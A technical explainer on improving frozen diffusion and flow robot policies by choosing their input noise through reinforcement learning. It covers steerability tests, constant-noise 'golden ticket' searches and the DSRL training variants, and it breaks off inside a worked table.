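# Steering diffusion and flow robot policies by optimizing their input noise

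## What it means to steer a robot policy through its noise

Noise steering is a way to improve a trained robot policy without retraining it. A policy is the program that maps what a robot senses to its next action, and many recent policies generate each action from random numbers, called noise. In noise steering, a second, much smaller network chooses those numbers. It learns which choices lead to successful actions through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

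In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) tested a method they call diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL) on a Franka robot arm. The arm had to pick up a cube and put it in a bowl. They trained a base policy on 10 human demonstrations, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 tries. Then they froze its weights and added a small network, the noise policy. Before each movement, the noise policy took the scene as input and chose the input noise *w*, the vector, normally drawn at random, that the base policy turns into an action. Its only feedback was a 1 if the cube dropped into the bowl and a 0 if it didn't.

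This can work only if the base policy can behave better than it usually does and some choice of w produces that better behaviour.

### From noise to an action

The cube policy came from imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning. People operate the robot while a computer records pairs of states and actions. The state s includes things like camera images, joint positions and perhaps a written instruction, and the action a is the person's motor command. A network then learns, through supervised training, to produce the recorded actions in the recorded states. This needs no reward, but it doesn't let the policy learn from its own successes and failures. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Two-Stage Post Training for Flow Based Embodied Models* that a running policy can end up in states that the demonstrations barely represent.

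Generative policies use randomness because people do the same job in different ways. Suppose a demonstrator picks up a mug by the handle nine times in ten and by the rim once in ten. A network that must give a single answer and is trained to minimize squared error will output a weighted average of the two grips, which may not grasp the mug. A generative policy instead samples a grip, usually the handle and occasionally the rim. The input noise, w, determines which grip it produces. Normally the computer draws w from a standard Gaussian, so each entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

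Flow matching is the simpler of the two common ways to turn w into an action. In training, take a demonstrated action a, draw some noise w, pick a time τ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x(τ) = (1 − τ)·w + τ·a

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. Along the straight line between them x moves with constant velocity a − w, and a network v learns to predict that velocity from x(τ), τ and s. It can't tell which noise and which action went into a given mixture, so it learns the average velocity over all the pairs that could have. To generate an action, start at a fresh w and follow the predicted velocity in short steps of size δ:

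x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ·v(x(τ), τ, s)

This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such steps with δ = 0.1. Its model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes images and a written instruction as input. Each run of the sampler yields an action chunk, a short sequence of actions (here 50) that the policy produces as one decision. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a VLA with 552 billion parameters, uses only four steps.

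Implementing this from the papers requires care with the signs, because Black and colleagues print the target velocity as noise minus action, which doesn't fit the Euler step they give. Rautela (2026) explains in *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* that the released code for the π models runs time the other way, from 1 at the noise to 0 at the action, and subtracts the velocity. With that convention, noise minus action is correct.

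Diffusion policies do the same job by an older route. Training corrupts demonstrated actions with varying amounts of noise, and a network learns to predict the noise. Sampling starts from w and repeats the update

next x = α·(x − β·predicted noise) + σ·fresh noise

where α, β and σ follow a fixed schedule. The cube policy trained with 100 noise levels and ran with 8 steps. It also produced one action at a time, a chunk of length one.

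The size of w depends on what the model generates. For small policies on the simulated RoboMimic tasks, a chunk of 4 actions with 7 numbers each takes 28 entries of noise. π0 takes 50 × 32 = 1,600 entries. World-action models, which generate predicted video and actions jointly, take far more. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) count 506,880 entries for the video noise of one such model, Cosmos3-Edge.

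### When w settles the action

The last term of the diffusion update, σ·fresh noise, matters a great deal for steering. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that one can set σ to zero in a model that has already finished training, with no retraining at all. Samplers of this kind go by the name DDIM. Flow matching with plain Euler steps has no such term to begin with. In both cases, once s and w are given, nothing random remains, and the whole sampling loop amounts to a fixed function:

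a = F(s, w)

All the policy's variety now sits in w. Steering means choosing w where the computer used to draw it.

The mug example shows what F can look like. Suppose the grasp is a single number, with demonstrations clustered narrowly around −1 for the handle and +1 for the rim. With randomly drawn noise, the base policy grasps the rim one time in ten. The paths of an exact flow cannot cross, so in one dimension they keep their order, and the highest 10% of noise values end at the rim while the rest end at the handle. The boundary is the 90th percentile of a standard Gaussian, about 1.28, so a noise value of 0.3 gives a handle grasp and 1.6 gives a rim grasp. A noise policy that outputs 1.6 whenever the mug is present will make the same base policy grasp the rim every time. With hundreds of dimensions, the regions are much less regular, but the mechanism is the same.

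With stochastic sampling, the state and w no longer determine the action. When σ is above zero, the standard setting in the original diffusion models (DDPM), the sampler adds new random vectors along the way, each as large as w, so the same w in the same state gives different actions on different runs. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) states that under this sampler "no single 'latent space' exists". Flow policies can lose this property too. Zhang and colleagues add a Gaussian draw to every flow step because they update the weights with reinforcement learning, and their algorithm needs a probability for each step. A noise policy paired with such a sampler would be rewarded or penalized partly for random draws it didn't choose. Some checkpoints may use a stochastic sampler by default, which one can check by running the policy twice with the same observation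 and the same w and comparing the actions.

### Reward, and three places to apply it

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

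In the cube task the reward comes at the end or never, so most decisions get no direct feedback. A critic, a network usually written Q(s, a), makes up for this by estimating the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The actor is the network that makes the choices, and training pushes it towards choices with high critic estimates. When a policy outputs chunks, the whole chunk is usually treated as one action.

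Noise steering fits into this if the learner treats F as part of the environment, along with the motors and the table. It can do so because F never changes. The noise policy is then the actor, w is its action, and almost any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will run.

There are other places to apply the reward. Fine-tuning changes the base policy's weights, which gives the most freedom. But it often means sending gradients back through the whole denoising chain, which Wagenmaker and colleagues describe as computationally intensive and numerically unstable. For models with billions of parameters, Liu and colleagues add the risk of eroding abilities from pretraining. Residual correction leaves the weights alone and adds a learned adjustment to the finished action, a = F(s, w) + Δ, so it can move the arm somewhere the base policy would not have sent it. Noise steering changes only the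 input, so whatever reaches the motors is still an output of the base policy. It requires only a way to submit w and read back a, which a company could offer over a network without releasing its weights. Another option, described by Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026) in *Beyond Noise Steering*, is to choose the noise and also inject learned features into the middle of the frozen generator.

### Support, density and KL divergence

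How much the condition "still an output of the base policy" restricts steering depends on the distinction between support and density. A policy's support in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives some probability, however small. Its density, or probability when the actions are countable, is how much it gives to each. In the mug example, the policy grasps the handle 90% of the time and the rim 10%, so both actions are in the support. It never hooks the mug from inside with one finger, so that action is outside the support.

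A support constraint limits which actions a new policy may choose, but not how often it may choose them. The policy may take the mug by the rim every time, but it may never hook it.

The usual alternative is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution p has moved from a reference distribution q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a)·ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum runs over all actions and becomes an integral when they are continuous. Let q be the base policy. A new policy that always takes the handle has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), about 0.1. One that always takes the rim has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), about 2.3, and one that ever hooks the mug has an infinite divergence. So a KL penalty also rules out actions outside the base policy's support, but it additionally penalizes favoring actions that are rare under the base policy. If the base policy took the rim once in a million tries, always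 taking it would give a KL divergence of 13.8, while a support constraint would still allow it without penalty.

This definition of support is hard to apply to real policies. Gaussian noise has some density everywhere, and a network fed with it may give a tiny density to almost any action, so the support in the strict sense may exclude almost nothing. People who refer to a diffusion policy's support usually mean the actions it produces with non-negligible density, which requires a cutoff. KL divergence can also be applied to the noise. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) uses it to limit how far the steered noise may drift from the standard Gaussian.

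### Earlier versions of the idea

Using reinforcement learning to choose the inputs to a frozen action generator predates diffusion policies. *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) addresses offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions out. The critic can badly misjudge actions missing from the data, because no trial corrects its errors, and the actor then learns to choose the actions the critic overestimates.

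To address this, Zhou and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions, with one network to compress an action into a short latent vector and another to decode it. They then trained a policy to choose the latent vector and let the decoder produce the action. They kept each latent entry within ±2, two standard deviations of the Gaussian prior, because they reasoned that likely latents decode to likely actions. They wanted a support constraint because they argued that the divergence penalties used in earlier methods can be too restrictive when a dataset contains diverse actions. For tasks where the critic could be trusted slightly beyond the data, they included the option of adding a small, bounded residual to the decoded action.

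*Parrot*, by Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), appeared the same month and is closer still to noise steering, since it ran reinforcement learning over the noise input of a pretrained generator while the robot practised. The generator was a normalizing flow, a network whose every layer has an exact inverse. A common type of layer splits its input into two halves, leaves one unchanged, and scales and shifts the other by amounts it computes from the unchanged half. The inverse computes the same amounts again, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. A stack of these layers is also invertible, so one can compute the noise that yields any action, and an actor that works in noise space can still produce every action. A variational autoencoder does not guarantee this. *Parrot* acknowledges in its conclusion that actions absent from the training data can become very improbable, which means the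 noise that yields them may be one that a Gaussian would almost never produce.

Image generators can also be steered through their starting noise. Eyring and colleagues (2024) optimized this noise against a reward for image quality in one-step text-to-image models, and Samuel and colleagues (2024) used it to generate images of rare concepts that a model otherwise tends to miss. Neither method needed reinforcement learning. An image takes one noise vector and can be scored immediately, whereas a robot policy needs a new vector for every decision, and the reward may not come until the end of the episode.

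With DSRL, Wagenmaker and colleagues knowingly gave up the guarantee that *Parrot* had, because normalizing flows have performed poorly as robot policies and diffusion policies have performed well. In theory the loss looks small, because *UniSteer* (2026) includes a proof that an exact flow pairs every action with exactly one noise vector if the velocity field is Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

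Real samplers can fall short of that ideal. If every demonstration in a given state shows the same action, a*, the ideal velocity there is (a* − x)/(1 − τ), which gets steeper without limit as τ approaches 1, so the Lipschitz condition fails. With ten Euler steps, the last one starts at τ = 0.9 and adds 0.1·(a* − x)/0.1 = a* − x, so the sampler lands on a* whatever w was. A trained network only approximates the ideal velocity, so its actions would rarely collapse completely to a single one, but very uniform demonstrations push in that direction. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a policy trained on narrow data might not leave the noise policy enough options.

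Even without a collapse, a sampler with few steps only approximates the exact flow. On five inputs to the VLA π0.5, Rautela needed 4 to 9 Euler steps to get within 5% of the exact endpoint, and 87 to 112 to get within 1%. The same kind of error appears when the process is run backwards to find the noise behind a given action, as in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026). According to *FlowDAgger* (2026), a simple reverse step is accurate enough for image models that use around a thousand steps, but with ten steps it leaves an error that can be a large fraction of a robot's small movements.

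Processing after the sampler also affects which actions the noise can produce. The π0.5 checkpoint in Rautela's study turns 320 numbers of noise into an action chunk of 70 numbers, so many noise vectors will generally produce the same chunk, but this need not make any actions unreachable. Clipping does. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) steers RoboMimic policies that clip every action to the range from −1 to 1, so no noise can produce an action outside that range.

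So a frozen policy may be unable to produce some actions, and may produce others only from noise that it hardly ever saw in training. Reinforcement learning will push the noise w towards whatever earns reward. Does freezing the base policy really limit that search to actions the demonstrators might have taken? If it does, how much does that restrict what the robot ends up doing after a few hundred such actions?

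## Judging whether a policy can be steered before training

Before training a noise policy, it is worth checking the base policy's steerability, which is how much its behaviour can improve through the choice of input noise alone. For steering to help, in each state where the robot fails, some noise vector must produce an action that would have worked. Different vectors must also produce noticeably different actions, or the learner has nothing to compare.

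Narrow demonstrations can defeat both conditions. Suppose a demonstrator always lowers the gripper at nearly the same point beside a part, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. An exact one-dimensional flow trained on this data would compute

position = average position + 2 mm × w

DSRL keeps each noise entry within a fixed bound, which is 1.5 in most of its RoboMimic experiments. At 2 mm per unit of noise, the noise policy could shift the gripper by at most 3 mm. If the camera has slipped and the robot misses by 10 mm, the correction needs w = 5. A standard Gaussian produces a value that extreme less than once in a million draws, so the base policy was almost never trained on one and may respond unpredictably. If the demonstrations had varied by 10 mm instead of 2 mm, w = 1 would have been enough.

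Some overlap in the actions that different noise vectors produce is useful, though. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect many vectors to decode to almost the same action when the demonstrator's behavior varies little. One version of DSRL uses this overlap, called noise aliasing, to learn about noise vectors it has never tried on the robot. Aliasing becomes a problem when no choice of noise changes the outcome.

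### Why the success rate of the base policy is a poor guide

Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance how much a given policy will gain from steering, and cannot guarantee that every diffusion policy is steerable. In their results, the base policy's success rate did not predict the gain. On ten simulated tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning from fixed datasets, every base policy succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time. After steering, success reached 93% on a task with a single cube and 88% on one with several objects in a scene, but stayed at 0% on a giant maze and a 3×3 puzzle. The base policies for those last two tasks may still have been steerable, because the learner also had to work out from fixed data which noise to choose, and eight of the ten rival methods also scored 0% on the maze.

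In the same paper, Wagenmaker and colleagues vary the base policy and then steer it on RoboMimic's Can task, where a simulated arm moves a can into a bin. Network size mattered a little. DSRL could steer policies of every width tested, even though their success rates before steering differed a lot. Policies with 512 and 1,024 units per layer succeeded about equally often before steering, but DSRL improved the larger one faster. The researchers suspect that the extra capacity captures more of the ways to do the task.

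Demonstration quality strongly affected the base policy but had much less effect on the steered policy. The dataset groups its operators as better, okay or worse. DSRL lagged only when the base policy was trained on demonstrations from the worst group. Its success rate soon caught up, although the final policy took slightly longer to finish the task. Training the base policy on all three groups together showed it more ways to do the task, but DSRL did no better as a result.

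Training for 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000 epochs made almost no difference to how well the policy could be steered. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a policy that has overfitted its demonstrations to be harder to steer. Changing the number of denoising steps, in training or at run time, also had almost no effect.

All of this evidence comes from one task, Can, where an ordinary policy already succeeds about four times in ten, so useful actions are clearly within reach. The cube policy, with its 10 demonstrations, is a harder test of narrow data, and DSRL still raised its success rate from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. A small dataset therefore doesn't necessarily leave too few actions to choose from. Steering depends on how much the actions vary in the states where the robot fails, which one can measure directly.

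### Searching for one good noise vector

The most direct test is to try some noise vectors and see whether any of them works better than random noise. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) do this in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* with a very simple rule: pick one vector w and feed it to the frozen policy at every decision, whatever the robot sees. They call the candidates lottery tickets, and a ticket that beats random noise is a golden ticket. The score of a ticket is its average discounted reward over M starting states:

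J(w) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ γᵗ·rₜ(m, w)

Here rₜ(m, w) is the reward at step t of an episode that begins in starting state m and uses w throughout. The search needs no gradients and trains no network. In its plainest form, random search, it goes like this:

1. Choose M starting states for the search and set others aside.
2. Draw N vectors from a standard Gaussian.
3. Run the policy with each vector from all M starting states, and compute J(w).
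4. Take the vector with the highest score, then compare it with the base policy on the starting states set aside earlier.

The last step reduces the chance of choosing a ticket that only did well by luck. A ticket with a true success rate of 50% has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding in all five of its episodes, so about three out of 100 such tickets will have a perfect score. With a fixed number of episodes, trying more tickets raises the chance of including a good one but also makes it harder to recognize.

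The cross-entropy method uses earlier results to decide what to try next. It starts from the same Gaussian, draws a batch of tickets and keeps the best-scoring fraction. It then moves the mean and standard deviation of each noise entry part of the way towards those of the kept tickets, and draws again. A minimum standard deviation stops the search from settling too early. The method returns the best-scoring ticket it has tried. Patil and colleagues combine it with sequential halving, which tests every candidate for a few episodes, drops the weak ones and uses the remaining episodes to test the rest.

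They found a golden ticket for 46 of 51 tasks, four of them on a real Franka arm. Of the other five, three were tasks that the base policy already completed every time. Success on Can rose from 42.8% to 95%, and on a simulated task of putting an eggplant in a sink it rose from 21% to 100%. These were large searches, with up to 5,000 tickets and 100 starting states per task. The searches on the real arm were much smaller:

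| Real-robot task | Base policy | Best ticket | Held-out episodes | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 80% | 98% | 50 | 6 tickets, 150 episodes, about 30 minutes |
| Assemble a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 | 22 tickets, 61 episodes, about 45 minutes |
| Pick up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 | 10 tickets, 50 episodes, about 11 minutes |
| Push a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 | 10 tickets, 50 episodes, about 10 minutes |

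The cup result rests on only 10 held-out episodes, so its size is uncertain. The cube search also found a ticket that succeeded in just 2 of 50 episodes. Changing only the noise, with the weights fixed, could therefore move success between 4% and 98%, which is very strong evidence that the policy can be steered.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it may have tried too few tickets. Patil and colleagues drew 200 tickets for Can, and only 2.5% beat the base policy. At that rate, a search with ten tickets has about a 22% chance of including at least one good ticket, and raising the chance to 95% takes 119 tickets. For π0 on a task from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks with written instructions, more than half of 200 tickets beat the base policy, so five tickets would usually include a good one. The size of the noise input doesn't predict how common good tickets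 are, since π0 takes a much larger input than the Can policy does.

A single search can also wrongly suggest that noise can't improve a policy, because the result depends on the random seed. On a simulated task of placing a carrot on a plate, where the base policy succeeded 72% of the time, three searches with different seeds produced tickets that scored 78.7%, 51.3% and 93% on held-out episodes.

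Even a thorough search for tickets can underestimate what a noise policy would achieve, because a ticket can't respond to what the robot sees. On RoboMimic's Square task, which involves fitting a nut over a peg, the best ticket scored 42.6%, while random noise scored 52.2%. But Ni and colleagues reached about 88% on the same task with a frozen diffusion policy by choosing part of the noise again at every decision. A golden ticket's score is therefore better evidence of a lower bound on what steering can achieve than of its limit.

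A ticket also has to match the task. With one ticket, a VLA succeeded 100% of the time on one LIBERO task and 0% on four others in the same group of ten. Related tasks can sometimes share a ticket. Searching for one ticket that worked for both opening and closing a drawer raised average success from 74.5% to 97.8%.

Random search took 32 minutes for two million simulated steps on Can, while DSRL took 827 minutes because it has to train networks. This speed advantage shrinks on a physical robot, where each ticket still needs real episodes, someone to reset the scene and a way to score the result.

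### Measuring how much the noise moves the action

It is possible to check whether noise changes the action without running an episode at all. Liu and colleagues needed such a check for world-action models, which take separate noise for the predicted video and for the actions. They had to decide which of the two to steer, and compared them as follows:

1. Take a recorded observation and generate a reference action chunk from the model's usual noise.
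2. Draw new video noise, keep the action noise fixed, and generate another chunk.
3. Go back to the original video noise, draw new action noise, and generate a chunk again.
4. For each new chunk, compute the root-mean-square difference from the reference: square the differences over all time steps and action coordinates, average them and take the square root.
5. Repeat over several observations and draws, then compare the averages for video and action noise.

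Changing the video noise moved the actions 6.1 times as much as changing the action noise on Cosmos3-Edge, 5.5 times on DreamZero-14B and 3.3 times on DreamZero-5B. The ratio also varied by task, from 3.0 to 7.5 across four tasks on DreamZero-14B. For two of the models, the measurements used 12 observations from two episodes, with four new noise draws per observation.

The probe measures how much the actions move, but not whether the movement helps. It was a good guide in this case, because steering the video noise with LoRN, a low-rank steering method, gave the highest success on nine of ten combinations of model and task. The exception was a moka pot task on DreamZero-5B, where DSRL did best by steering the action noise. The probe measures the change in each model's own action units, so a larger number for one model doesn't mean it is more steerable than another.

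Most robot policies have only one noise input, so the ratio can't be computed, but redrawing the noise is still useful for examining the actions themselves. One can generate 50 or so action chunks from different noise, using an observation from just before a typical failure, and compare their spread with the correction the robot needs. In the gripper example, a spread of 2 mm against an error of 10 mm would have revealed the problem before any training. If some of the chunks would clearly have worked, the policy is a good candidate for steering. If none would have, the conclusion is less clear, since a useful action may be rare, or the mistake may have happened several decisions earlier.

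Ni and colleagues use a finer probe that finds which directions in noise space matter. They take 64 states, draw one noise vector for each, and nudge its entries one at a time by 0.05. Dividing the change in the action chunk by 0.05 gives an estimate of the policy's local sensitivity to that entry. With the results for state j in a matrix Rⱼ, one row per noise entry, they average over the N states:

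C = (1/N) Σⱼ Rⱼ Rⱼᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are directions in noise space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared response along its direction. If all 28 directions in a RoboMimic policy affected the action equally, any 8 would carry 28.6% of the response. For diffusion policies on three tasks, the 8 directions with the largest eigenvalues carried at least 97.9%, and for flow policies they carried between 84.2% and 98.1%. Most directions therefore hardly affect the action, so a learner that explores them all evenly wastes much of its exploration.

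This probe requires running the policy at every state, once for each noise entry and once for the reference. That is 1,856 runs for 28 entries and about 102,000 for π0. The video noise of Cosmos3-Edge would require more than 32 million runs, which is infeasible.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether the sensitive directions were the right ones to steer. On Square, steering the 8 most sensitive directions gave 83.8% success, against 34.6% for 8 random directions. But steering the 8 least sensitive directions gave 49.8%, so sensitivity doesn't fully predict how useful a direction is to steer. Less sensitive directions may still matter because a tiny movement can decide whether a part slides into place. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between the random and the least sensitive directions may be partly chance.

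### Pretraining for wider coverage

If the base policy turns out to offer too few actions, whoever has the demonstrations can train it differently. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) ask what a policy needs from pretraining so that reinforcement learning can improve it later. Their condition is that in every state the policy should give each action at least some fixed share c of the probability that the demonstrator gives it:

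π(a | s) ≥ c · π_demo(a | s)

With c = 0.1, the policy needs up to about ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a particular action, and with c = 0 it may never produce it.

Ordinary behavioural cloning can assign zero probability to an action the demonstrator sometimes takes. Suppose the demonstrator regrasps an object 5% of the time in some state, and the dataset contains ten visits to that state. The chance that none of the ten shows a regrasp is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If none does, a policy that copies the observed frequencies never regrasps there, and practice with that policy won't reveal that regrasping works. The paper includes a proof for finite sets of states and actions that in some tasks, with too few demonstrations, at least half of all datasets yield a cloned policy whose support excludes every policy nearly as good as the demonstrator.

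The remedy is to allow for what the demonstrator might have done but happened not to show. If a state has n recorded actions, n(a) of them equal to a, and A possible actions in total, then starting from a uniform prior the estimate becomes

π(a | s) = (n(a) + 1) / (n + A)

With two possible actions and ten demonstrations that all show the same one, the missing action has an estimated probability of 1/12, about 8%. After 1,000 identical demonstrations, the estimate falls to about 0.1%. The final policy mixes a small share of this estimate into the ordinary clone, so its actions vary more where demonstrations are scarce and stay close to the demonstrations where they are plentiful. Adding equal randomness everywhere would also cover the missing action, but it would make the policy worse in states where the right action is already clear.

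Robot actions are continuous, so they cannot be counted. Instead, Wagenmaker and colleagues resample the demonstrations with replacement many times and train a simple action predictor on each version. Where the predictions differ, the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain given the data. They then train a diffusion policy in the usual way, except that they add Gaussian noise to each demonstrated action, with a covariance that matches the spread of the predictions in that state.

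This barely changed how well the policy performed on its own. On seven LIBERO kitchen tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded 11.4% of the time and the new one 12.3%. But DSRL improved the new policy efficiently and failed with the ordinary one, so two policies with nearly the same success rate can differ greatly in steerability. On RoboMimic, the gain in steerability was large on Square and modest on Lift and Can, where DSRL needed roughly half as many samples to reach 75% success with the new policy. The modest gain on Can fits the earlier ablation, in which more varied demonstrations made no difference to steering on that task.

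A further experiment on Lift showed that the benefit came mainly from having better actions to choose from at run time, and that exploration during practice contributed little. The experiment used best-of-N sampling, which draws several actions from the frozen policy and executes the one the critic rates highest. Success was 82.7% when the ordinary policy collected the practice data and the new policy supplied the candidate actions, and 29.4% when the roles were reversed. Best-of-N also did better with the new policy on a physical WidowX arm, with 16 successes in 20 at picking up a banana, against 10 for the ordinary policy, and 13 against 5 at putting corn in a pot. These trials did not test noise steering itself.

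Too much added noise lowers both the policy's initial success and what reinforcement learning achieves afterwards. The method also requires retraining the base policy, so it can't help someone who has only a vendor's finished model. Coverage doesn't guarantee fast learning either, because an action can be available and still take a long time to find.

### A checklist before training

1. Make sure the sampler is deterministic before testing anything else.

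2. Run 20 or more episodes with random noise and save the observations. Any success shows that a workable sequence of noise exists from that starting state. No success in 20 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and Liu and colleagues did improve a policy that had failed every unsteered trial on a physical robot. It does mean that a learner with only a success signal may wait a long time for its first reward.

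3. At a dozen observations, including some from shortly before failures, draw about 50 noise vectors each and look at the resulting actions. If they hardly vary, or vary far less than the correction the task needs, expect little from steering.

4. If the model has more than one noise input, redraw each separately and start with the one that moves the actions most. Keep the other as a fallback.

5. Try about ten constant noise vectors from five starting states each. Retest the best one or two on at least 25 new starting states, and run the base policy from the same ones. A clear gain is good evidence that steering will work. If there is none, try more vectors or a second seed before giving up, and remember that a noise policy that responds to the scene may succeed where every constant vector fails.

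6. If the actions are too uniform and the demonstrations are available, collect more varied ones or retrain with noise where the data is thin. Without access to the data, a residual correction to the action is the more promising route.

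## Training a noise policy from reward

Once a base policy looks steerable, the next job is to train a noise policy for it.

### The base policy becomes part of the environment

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, and r(s, a) the reward. The frozen base policy computes a = F(s, w), so Wagenmaker and colleagues write F(s, w) wherever a appears:

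P_W(s′ | s, w) = P(s′ | s, F(s, w))

r_W(s, w) = r(s, F(s, w))

Treating the noise w as the action defines a new decision problem with the same states, starting positions and discount factor. The substitution is exact, because a given sequence of noises takes the robot through the same states and earns the same rewards in both problems. The best noise policy therefore produces the best behaviour that the base policy can achieve by changing only its noise.

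The state s has to include everything the base policy takes as input. If F also uses the previous camera frame, that frame belongs in s, since otherwise the outcome of choosing w depends on information that s doesn't contain. *OGPO* (2026) extends the definition to samplers that add fresh noise during sampling, by letting F(s, w) stand for a distribution over actions. The problem is still well defined, but learning is harder.

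Treating a whole chunk as one action makes it easier to learn from a distant reward, but the learner then doesn't use the camera images recorded while the chunk runs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a success 200 robot steps away keeps 13% of its value if every step is a separate decision, and 60% if the policy decides once every four steps.

### Why forward passes are enough

To improve, the noise policy needs to know which change in w would raise the expected reward. The obvious way to find out is to train a critic Q(s, a) on actions and follow its gradient back to the noise. By the chain rule,

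∇w Q(s, F(s, w)) = Jᵀ ∇a Q(s, a)

where J, the Jacobian, holds the response of each action entry to each noise entry. For a flow policy with ten Euler steps, J is a product of ten matrices of the form I + δ·∂v/∂x. Computing the gradient this way takes the policy's weights and enough memory for the intermediate results of every step. It can also be unstable. If each of the ten steps stretched some direction by a factor of 1.5, the gradient along it would grow 58-fold.

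DSRL avoids computing J by training a critic Q_W(s, w) that takes the noise w itself as input. The critic is small, so its gradient with respect to w takes little compute, and the base policy needs only forward passes.

Sending the gradient through the base policy is more practical if the policy generates its action in one step. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) does this, arguing that a separate critic for noise approximates the critic on actions inaccurately. *AWLS* (2026) does something similar with recorded data, training a small network to adjust the noise so that the base policy reproduces the better demonstrations. Both methods need a one-step policy and access to its internals, so they don't suit π0 or a model available only through an API.

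DSRL can work with access only to the input w and the output a, but some of its experiments also used internal data from the base policy. On a WidowX arm, the noise policy received image features from the base policy's encoder. For π0 on a physical robot, it received a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside the VLA. A vendor's interface might not return this data. In simulation, Wagenmaker and colleagues instead trained a small image encoder from scratch, which was enough to steer π0.

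### DSRL-SAC

The simpler variant of DSRL applies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to the new problem. SAC gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random, so that it goes on exploring. Here the actor is the noise policy, μ. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each noise entry, and the computer draws w from the resulting Gaussian and squashes it into a fixed range. Training goes like this:

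1. Read the state s, draw w from μ and ask the base policy for a = F(s, w).
2. Execute a, observe the reward r and the next state s′, and save (s, w, r, s′) in a replay buffer.
3. Take a random batch from the buffer. For each entry, draw a noise w′ from μ in state s′ and compute the target y = r + γ·(Q̄_W(s′, w′) − α·ln μ(w′ | s′)).
4. Adjust the noise critic to reduce the average of (Q_W(s, w) − y)².
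5. Draw new noise from μ in the saved states, and adjust μ to reduce the average of α·ln μ(w | s) − Q_W(s, w).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 20 times before the next decision.

Q̄_W is a copy of the critic that moves 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, which keeps the targets steady. If the episode has ended in success, the target is r. The temperature α sets the size of the bonus for randomness, and SAC adjusts it to hold the entropy of μ near a chosen value. Wagenmaker and colleagues set that value to 0 in most experiments and to −d/2 for π0 in simulation, where d is the number of noise entries that μ chooses. For a Gaussian, these entropies correspond to standard deviations of about 0.24 and 0.15 per entry.

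The buffer stores the noises themselves, so the updates never need the base policy. The base policy runs once per decision, as it would if no noise policy were being trained.

### DSRL-NA and noise aliasing

DSRL-SAC learns about a noise mainly by trying it on the robot. The noise-aliased variant, DSRL-NA, also uses the fact that different noises often decode to nearly the same action. It has two critics, Q_A for actions and Q_W for noises, and three losses.

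The action critic learns from what happened on the robot:

L_A = average of (Q_A(s, a) − r − γ·Q̄_A(s′, F(s′, w′)))², with w′ drawn from μ in state s′

The noise critic then learns to predict the action critic's estimate for whatever action a noise produces:

L_W = average of (Q_W(s, w) − Q_A(s, F(s, w)))², with w drawn from a standard Gaussian

Finally, the noise policy learns to choose noises that the noise critic rates highly:

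L_μ = −average of Q_W(s, w), with w drawn from μ in state s

In practice, Wagenmaker and colleagues add SAC's bonus for randomness to this last loss. The second loss matters most. To compute it, the computer draws a noise that the robot may never have tried, runs the base policy F, and looks up the estimated value of the resulting action. This doesn't require moving the robot, and no gradient passes through F, which only supplies the action to evaluate.

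Take the mug from earlier, where noise above about 1.28 gives a rim grasp and lower noise gives a handle grasp. Suppose the handle is greasy, so only the rim grasp works. Each episode is a single grasp with a reward of 1 or 0. Every estimate starts at 0.2, and each trial moves the relevant estimate halfway to the observed reward. The robot tries w = 0.3, grasps the handle and fails. Then it tries w = 1.6, grasps the rim and succeeds. The action critic's estimate falls to 0.1 for the handle and rises to 0.6 for the rim. Here are the estimates for four noises, two of which the robot has never tried:

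| Noise | Resulting grasp | Estimate if each trial updates only the noise tried | Estimate with noise aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (tried) | Handle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Handle | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.6 (tried) | Rim | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | Rim | 0.2 | 0.6 |

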